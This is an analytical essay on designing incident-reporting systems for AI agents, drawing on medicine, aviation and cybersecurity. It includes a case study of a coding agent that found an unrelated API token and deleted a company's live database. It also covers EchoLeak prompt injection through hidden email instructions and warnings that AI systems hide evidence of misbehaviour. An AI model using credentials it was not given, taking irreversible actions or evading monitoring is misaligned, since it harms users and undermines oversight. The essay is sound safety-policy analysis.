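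Organizations can also encourage reporting by means other than immunity. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* cites a study in which nurses who had received training were almost three times as likely to report incidents as those who had not. Support from managers and feedback on earlier reports were also associated with more reporting. An AI company could provide all three for its engineers without a new law.

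### Whether candour brings lawsuits

The University of Michigan's health system took a different approach in 2001, when it began telling patients when its care had injured them, apologising, and offering compensation where it judged the care to be at fault. It continued to defend care that it considered reasonable. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared the years before and after the full programme began.

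| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The Michigan health system's total liability costs, adjusted for the number of patients, fell by about 59%, but malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in the state during part of this period. The health system employed its own doctors and ran its own insurance company, so it could offer a settlement without persuading an outside insurer. A later study compared Massachusetts hospitals that had similar programmes with other hospitals and found smaller benefits. Some of the hospitals with the programmes had fewer new claims or lower legal costs than expected, and none did worse.

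Both studies measured claims and costs rather than injuries to patients, so they are good evidence that a hospital can afford to be honest, but they do not establish that its patients became safer. A hospital can also tell a patient everything about what happened without sharing it with other hospitals.

Studdert and colleagues (2007) used a model to predict that disclosure would probably increase litigation. They pointed out that most patients injured by negligent care never sue, often because they do not know what happened. If a hospital tells all of them, the new claims could outnumber those that honesty prevents. At Michigan, litigation fell instead, perhaps because the hospital offered money along with the explanation.

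Laws that protect only the apology have a worse record. Many American states forbid plaintiffs to use a doctor's apology as evidence. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, found that these laws made lawsuits more likely against doctors who do not regularly perform surgery and made little difference for surgeons. An apology can alert a patient to a mistake, and the patient may still need money.

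Fear of lawsuits evidently affects what people are willing to report. In one survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports could not be used in court. The survey measured what physicians expected to do, so it may exaggerate the effect. But Danish operators and investigators did react sharply when their reports became public.

For an AI developer, Michigan's approach would work best with a small number of identifiable victims. A company whose agent broke into three other companies could tell each one what happened and pay for the damage. It could not settle with prosecutors or regulators in the same way. OpenAI cooperated with Hugging Face, but California's attorney general still sued OpenAI.

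The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and publishes its conclusions. Federal law prevents plaintiffs from using the Board's reports in a lawsuit for damages, but they can still use the underlying facts. Other airlines can therefore read about the cause of a crash, and the victims can still sue. If AI investigations had the same rule, a company would have a weaker case for keeping its whole account secret because of lawsuits.

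### Seven choices in nine industries

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identify seven choices that the designer of any such system has to make:

1. whether the goal is learning or accountability
2. who reports, and to whom
3. whether to cover safety, security or violations of rights
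4. whether to include hazards and near misses or only actual harm
5. whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
6. who can know the reporter's identity
7. what happens after a report arrives

The first choice, the reporting system's goal, affects most of the others. A regulator that wants to penalise careless companies needs names, compulsory reports and the power to investigate. A body that wants to hear about mistakes nobody else noticed has to convince people that reporting is safe. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a country may need separate systems for the two goals. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a US government workshop, similarly distinguishes continuous sharing for prevention from formal notification of an authority.

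Compulsory systems usually cover deaths, serious injuries and other severe harm, and voluntary ones are better suited to near misses. Near misses provide far more cases to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

A voluntary system can also fail because too few companies join. NASA runs a confidential scheme for American railways modelled on ASRS, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA's neutrality was evidently not enough to attract and keep them. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in the design of ASRS, and pilots had a personal reason to file because a report could save them from a suspension.

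Some of the best evidence of reduced harm comes from a cybersecurity reporting system built for accountability. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that stopped exempting breaches of encrypted data when the thief also took the key. Companies may have improved their security because they feared the consequences of a report. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft, but they are a closer measure of harm than the number of reports.

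Companies can also evade a badly written reporting requirement. When rules about safety defects were unclear, American carmakers denied that problems were defects or sent regulators confusing answers. One manufacturer later recalled cars for a fault it had said was not a safety issue. Cybersecurity also has too many overlapping rules. Its 22 federal agencies run at least 45 reporting requirements, which makes it difficult to combine the data.

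A cybersecurity board modelled on the NTSB, which some have proposed, would address a different weakness, that companies investigate their own incidents. The NTSB cannot regulate, and it lets the companies involved contribute to its investigations, which gives them access to information they want. It can also demand evidence. The Cyber Safety Review Board had no such power, so its inquiry into Microsoft depended on cooperation. A new board would be suited to investigating a few serious incidents each year, but another organisation would have to collect reports of near misses.

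### A reporting system for AI agents

Accascina's article is about the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposal to bring something like ASRS to AI. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, published a draft of the proposal on 4 August 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors. The draft was still open for comments in early September, according to the Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. SAFE does not appear to have started taking reports since, so nobody can yet say whether it works.

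Members would have to report an incident if an AI system entered someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information or kept probing a live target after its operator became suspicious. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that members would have to report an incident even if the model believed it was in a simulation. That rule would have covered Anthropic's PyPI incident, in which the model had concluded that its surroundings were simulated.

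A member would have four business days to send SAFE a confidential report, 30 days to publish a preliminary account where appropriate, and 90 days to describe its repairs. It would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The table applies Wei and Heim's seven choices to the two systems.

| Choice | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
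| Goal | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, mostly pilots, to NASA | Member organisations, to the exchange |
| Type of incident | Safety | Mainly security |
| Closeness to harm | Hazards and near misses; accidents go to other agencies | Actual breaches and some near misses |
| Duty to report | Voluntary | Members agree to report |
| Identity | NASA removes names and destroys originals | Confidential first report, later public account where appropriate |
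| Afterwards | Alerts, newsletter, public database | Analysis, recommended safeguards, some publication |

When SAFE's supporters compare it with ASRS, they blur the difference between investigating accidents and collecting people's reports of their own mistakes. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that software recording an agent's actions could serve as its flight recorder. But flight recorders provide evidence for crash investigators, whereas ASRS relies mainly on self-reports. SAFE would ask companies for evidence of serious breaches, the kind of event that ASRS hands to other agencies, and would offer them no legal protection in return. Julien Soriano, also of Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security specialists traditionally exchange information about attackers, but they may find it harder to share information about their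 own employer's failures.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) noted that Google was also absent at its launch. Unless they join, SAFE will receive little information from the developers behind most of the year's best-known breaches.

Accascina's main objection is that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. The draft promises neutral governance but admits governments only as observers. Accascina wants public institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons. Individual reports would stay confidential, while the lessons would be public by default. The company involved could point out errors and risks, but would not decide alone what is safe to publish.

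The federal government may build its own channel for reporting incidents. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that a body called the Super Intelligence Force had asked the official Emil Michael to set up ways to report incidents. Developers will presumably want to know whether those who receive their reports can also punish them.

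### Why the aviation model may not fit AI developers

Removing a pilot's name hides who filed a report because the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) receives about 2,000 reports a week. Removing names would protect leading AI developers less well, because there are only a few of them and their incidents are distinctive. Even with every name removed, readers would recognize OpenAI in a report about hundreds of agents that shared a message board and attacked a platform for AI models.

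These developers also compete closely. Wei and Heim note that the developers have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which other developers may need to understand a failure. Unlike a pilot reporting a confusing runway sign, a developer that explains how its training encouraged an agent to cheat might reveal part of a valuable method to rivals.

Pilots can also expect someone else to notice their mistakes. A reader of Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores, pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place whether or not anyone reports it, while outsiders often learn of an AI incident only when the developer tells them. Immunity gives a company less reason to report an incident that is unlikely to be discovered, because staying silent is already fairly safe. Flores also doubted that legislators would offer AI companies immunity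 after the summer's breaches.

Having few developers makes private warnings easier. Irregular passed Anthropic's warning to other clients within days, without a national database. But far more businesses use agents than develop them, and most of those users have no such connection. ASRS is a better model for them, because thousands of travel agencies, shops and hospitals could report near misses without anyone guessing which one had filed a report.

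Companies could also learn from outside testers. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and a coordination centre that would pass their findings to every affected company. Longpre and Appel write that a researcher who finds a flaw affecting several developers may currently tell only one of them, or nobody. The tester who warned the booking vendor could have used such a centre to reach other companies whose agents had the same weakness.

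ASRS protects the person who reports, not the aircraft's manufacturer. NASA's analysts remove the pilot's name but keep the aircraft model, so they can search the database for a particular fault on the Boeing 737. A system for AI agents could likewise withhold the names of the travel agency and its employee but name the booking product, so that other customers would know which setting to check. The product's vendor might object, but it would receive no less protection than Boeing does.

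## What a useful incident report would contain

Even if a reporting scheme protects the people who report incidents, others will learn little from it unless the form asks about causes. Researchers and officials have proposed several sets of questions for AI incidents, which differ most in how much a company could leave out while still answering every question.

### Four sets of questions

Ezell and colleagues identify the evidence that would test each of their three groups of causes (system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors). An investigator would need the user's prompt to check for a vague request, the surrounding software's own logs to check for a fault there, and the developer's record of what changed between versions to check for a problem in training. Among the activity logs, only the agent's written reasoning, its actions and details such as timestamps help with all three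 groups.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, to illustrate the problem. An attacker could get Copilot to reveal private data by sending an email containing hidden instructions. Public notices showed that Copilot's filters had failed. But outsiders could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for its user's request or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. Without the logs, they also could not judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate.

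*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, proposes a form for compulsory reports to an authority. The form draws on twelve databases and documents about AI harms, and on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. It is most detailed on harm, with seven types and seven measures of severity, such as how long the harm lasted and whether anyone can put it right. Companies would also have to report near misses, because the conditions that prevented harm may be worth copying. For technical information, the form relies on model cards and similar documents, which describe a product in general rather than what it did in a particular incident.

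Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, reduced 88 possible report items to 29 for the OECD. They made only seven compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. They made the date, the system's name and the steps for reproducing the incident optional. They wanted anyone to be able to submit a report, and a victim could not answer many technical questions. They add that countries may want extra guidelines for getting information about causes from people with privileged access.

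The most demanding questions are in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, a proposal listed on METR's *Updates* page under 28 July 2026. It covers incidents in which an agent acts against its developer's or user's intentions. According to The Decoder's summary, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedy would work.

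| Information | Ezell and colleagues | Dixon and Frase | Perset and colleagues | METR | Who or what could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Little detail | Seven types, seven measures of severity | Type and severity compulsory | Not the focus | Press office, victims |
| Model and version | Exact version | Model and system cards | Optional | Every model involved | Press office |
| User's request, standing instructions | Redacted in the report, complete for investigators | Only the system's purpose | Only the type of task | Conditions of the incident | Logs |
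| Tools and permissions | Yes | Not listed | Only the level of autonomy | Conditions of the incident | Logs, account settings |
| Safeguards | Logs from filters and similar software | Those in place beforehand | Not listed | Those active at the time | Logs, interviews |
| Agent's written reasoning | Redacted in the report, complete for investigators | Not listed | Not listed | How it developed | Logs |
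| Training | Records kept for investigators | Description of training data | Optional | Which training encouraged the behaviour | Training records |
| Staff decisions | Not listed | Weak governance, in general terms | "Human error" as an option | Staff interviews | Interviews |
| Remedy | Not listed | Response to the incident | Optional | Whether it would address the cause | Press office; tests of its effect |
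| Repeating the incident | Settings, access to the model | Not listed | Optional steps | Outsiders rerun the models | Engineers with access |

A company's press office could fill in all seven of the OECD's compulsory fields from a statement it had already written. After the Kiro outage, for example, Amazon could have described a brief interruption, ticked "human error" and attached its own post. Each answer would have been defensible, but the form would not have required Amazon to say whether its agent had asked for confirmation.

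Logs could show what OpenAI's agents were doing when the alert went off on 27 June, but not why staff let the test continue. Staff interviews could help explain that, but of the four proposals, only METR's specifically includes them.

METR's questions also take the most work to answer. Investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. To be more thorough, a developer might have to retrain a model without some of its data to see what changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

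Within a month of making this proposal, METR accepted much narrower terms for the review by Wijk and colleagues at OpenAI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that these terms excluded how and why the behaviour arose, which is half of what METR had said an investigation should cover.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database, which was hosted by the cloud provider Railway. The agent was running in Cursor, a programming tool, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS and Railway have published accounts of the incident, but Cursor and Anthropic apparently have not.

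PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the first account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent had been doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes away from live data. It found login details that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage. To do so, it looked for an API token, a kind of password that lets software give commands to Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete the volume holding the live data. Railway's system did not require confirmation.

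Crane wrote that the backups were also lost, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and that the newest copy PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails.

Crane blames Cursor for advertising protections that did not work, and Railway for overly powerful tokens, deletions without confirmation and badly designed backups. The post has less about PocketOS's own part. Crane admits that PocketOS stored the token, but argues that it would not have done so if Railway had explained what the token could do. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticises Railway's tokens but also questions PocketOS's decision to keep one in its code.

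The post gives a lot of space to the agent's "confession", in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* sensibly warned readers that some details came from the chatbot itself. The confession also makes one of the rules sound clearer than it was. The agent quoted an instruction against destructive "git commands", which change a project's code and its history, but it is open to interpretation whether that rule also covered a command to a cloud host.

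Railway replied within days with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Abdelwahab reported that the company had recovered the database and PocketOS had all its data back. The title blames the customer's AI and offers guardrails as the answer, and much of the post promotes Railway's own products for agents. But Abdelwahab also admits that, until that week, a deletion ordered through Railway's API, its interface for other software, took effect immediately, while a person using the website had 48 hours to undo one. Abdelwahab further acknowledges that the process for creating tokens made it easy to choose one with more access than the job required. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* took the post as an apparent admission of some culpability.

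### A one-page report

The report below combines the two accounts. "Known" means the parties agree, or a party in a position to know has stated something nobody disputes. "Held by" names a party that probably has the answer but has not published it. The final two rows are inferences from the other rows.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Event | On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the volume holding PocketOS's live database with one command | Known |
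| System | Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 | Known; Cursor's version and settings held by PocketOS and Cursor |
| Request | Routine work in staging | Known in outline; exact wording held by PocketOS |
| Instructions | Rules against guessing and against destructive git commands | Known in part; full text held by PocketOS and Cursor |
| Sequence | Mismatched login details, search for a token, deletion | Known in outline; full log held by PocketOS and Cursor |
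| Human approval | Whether anyone approved the command, or had let the agent run commands without asking | Held by PocketOS and Cursor |
| Token's reach | The whole Railway account | Known |
| Narrower tokens | Crane: Railway offered none. Abdelwahab: a customer could limit one to a workspace, project or environment | Disputed |
| Chance to undo | None through the API, 48 hours on the website | Known |
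| Backups | Crane: deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab: they looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies elsewhere | Disputed |
| Harm | Rental firms lacked up to three months of bookings and rebuilt records by hand | Known; number of firms held by PocketOS |
| Recovery | Railway restored the database | Known; time taken and copy used held by Railway |
| Reasoning before the deletion | The agent's explanation dates from afterwards | Held by PocketOS, Cursor and perhaps Anthropic |
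| Training | Whether the model tends to look for passwords it was not given | Held by Anthropic |
| Remedies | Railway delays API deletions and the deletion of backups by 48 hours, and is reviewing how customers choose tokens | Known; any changes at PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic held by them |
| Probable root causes | A token that could delete live data was within the agent's reach; API deletions took effect immediately; the agent chose to delete without checking | Inference |
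| Contributing factors | Unclear choice of tokens; backups that seemed lost; no recent copy that PocketOS could restore itself | Inference |

PocketOS could fill several of the gaps by publishing the agent's log with passwords and customer data removed. Only Anthropic could check how it trained the model, as it did in another incident when it searched for the root cause of Claude Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

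### What the joined accounts reveal

Three causes are clearer to a reader who has both Crane's post and Abdelwahab's. Someone who read only Crane's would conclude that Railway had no way to undo a deletion or limit a token, while someone with only Abdelwahab's might conclude that an agent had got past good safeguards.

The first is the combination of a wrong guess and a token that worked everywhere. If the agent's explanation is right, it guessed that the volume belonged only to staging. Crane reports this mistake, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway let customers limit a token to one environment. With a token limited to staging, the same guess would not have damaged live data.

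But telling customers to choose a narrower token may not be enough. PocketOS needed its token to manage web addresses, presumably including those of its live service. Abdelwahab lists limits by workspace, project and environment, but does not explain whether a customer could set such a token to allow changes to addresses and forbid deletions. If customers could not do this, a token limited to the live environment could still have destroyed the database. Crane seems to have been wrong that customers could not limit tokens by environment, but may have been right that they could not limit them by operation.

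The second cause is that Railway already delayed deletions made on its website but did not delay those sent by software, as the agent's was. Crane saw only that the deletion was immediate, and Abdelwahab adds that the website had a delay. Other hosts can therefore check whether each safeguard on their websites also applies to commands from software.

The third is confusion about the backups, which probably made the harm worse. Crane says that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Yet Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site copies for every customer. If so, the rental firms spent Saturday rebuilding records that still existed. Crane could not have known this, and Abdelwahab does not mention the long wait. Another host reading both accounts might check whether its support staff can quickly find out which copies have survived.

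Even a one-sided account can help others learn. In the Railway help forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum linked to Crane's post and asked what the company would change. One customer replied that they had added a separate backup after reading Crane's post. That precaution was sensible even if Crane was wrong about what happened to the backups. Crane had also advised Railway's customers to check their tokens and backups that day, which was more practical than anything in Meta's or Google's first statements.

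### Five additions and their costs

The PocketOS case suggests five features that would make incident reports more useful. Some already appear in other proposals, and how the five apply to PocketOS is an inference.

A company could send a quick notice and follow it with a fuller report. METR similarly suggests narrow first investigations that give the public basic facts while longer ones continue. The EU's Code of Practice also separates first and final reports. Even without knowing why the agent had acted as it did, Railway could have told customers on the Saturday that API deletions were immediate and that they should move powerful tokens out of their agents' reach.

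The main risk of a quick notice is that it can help attackers. If Railway had published a warning before it added the delay, anyone with a stolen token could have learned from it how to destroy data before the owner could react. Railway could have limited that risk by first telling customers only to move their tokens, and explaining why after the repair. Writing a notice would also have taken time from the engineers who were trying to recover the data, so it should cover only what happened, what others should check, what is still unknown and when the next account will appear.

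Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, so a company could pair a public summary with a confidential annex. Ezell and colleagues propose a similar division, with redacted logs in the report and complete ones available to investigators on request. In the PocketOS case, the annex could hold the full log, the customers' names and Cursor's private instructions. The public summary would still need to include the token's scope and the missing delay, since other companies could act on those.

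An annex can also end up containing most of the important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this can happen, although it concerns the pace of AI research and not an incident. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An incident report could include a similar list so that readers would know what kind of evidence was missing.

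Whoever holds the annexes also has to protect them. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A government office would face the same risk. Ezell and colleagues also warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse what they receive.

Separate fields for observation and inference would help readers treat an agent's confession with caution. In the PocketOS report, the deletion command is an observation. The claim that the agent was trying to fix mismatched login details is an inference, unless its earlier reasoning confirms it. This matters because the remedy depends on the explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that if a model was merely confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval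 might be enough. A model that intends to subvert its controls would find a way around the filter, so its developer would need stronger and more expensive protection.

Keeping the two apart takes some staff time because someone has to trace each claim to its evidence. Lawyers may also object to a field for inferences, since an engineer's early theory could be wrong and still appear in a lawsuit. A company could reduce that risk by stating how confident it is in each inference and what evidence would change its mind. If it left the field blank, readers would probably supply their own explanation, as many did with the confession.

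A dated list of corrections would help people who find an old version, but none of the three proposed forms includes one. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an automatically written entry, summarises the event as the loss of the database and all its backups, with "significant data loss", and does not mention the recovery. It also describes a 30-hour outage, which may be a misunderstanding, because Crane's 30 hours were the time since the deletion, and PocketOS had its customers working again from the old backup before the post appeared.

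For this incident, the list could have just three entries: Crane's statement of 25 April that recent bookings were gone, Railway's recovery of the data, with its date, and an explanation of what had happened to the backups. Keeping such a list takes little work, but it puts a company's mistakes in one place for journalists and opposing lawyers to find. Some companies might respond by publishing later or saying less. The people who maintain databases would also have to check the list, or the old version would remain there.

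Finally, a report could include a test for others to run on their own systems. The OECD's optional "steps to reproduce" come closest, but repeating a deletion is often dangerous, and few companies can recreate another's setup. A search for the same conditions is safer. Anthropic found its own breaches in July by searching its records for something OpenAI had described. After the PocketOS deletion, a company using coding agents could have made these checks:

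1. Search every file its agents can read for passwords and tokens.
2. Find out what each token can delete, and whether anyone can undo the deletion.
3. Search the agents' logs for commands that used a token nobody had supplied for that task.
4. Restore a recent backup from a different host, to prove that it works.

The first two checks might take a small company an afternoon. The third could take much longer and produce false alarms, because agents often have good reasons to read configuration files. Publishing the test carries a small security risk because it reminds attackers to look for tokens in the same places, but many of them will already know to do that.

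The third check also depends on trustworthy logs, so an agent should not be able to edit the record of its own actions. In October, METR warned that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

Companies may also delete the logs before anyone asks for them. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic kept prompts and responses for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some business customers had agreements under which it normally stored nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation seems necessary. After an incident like the one at PocketOS, the affected company, the maker of its coding tool and the model's developer would all need to act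 within days to preserve the relevant records, even if nobody had yet decided to investigate.
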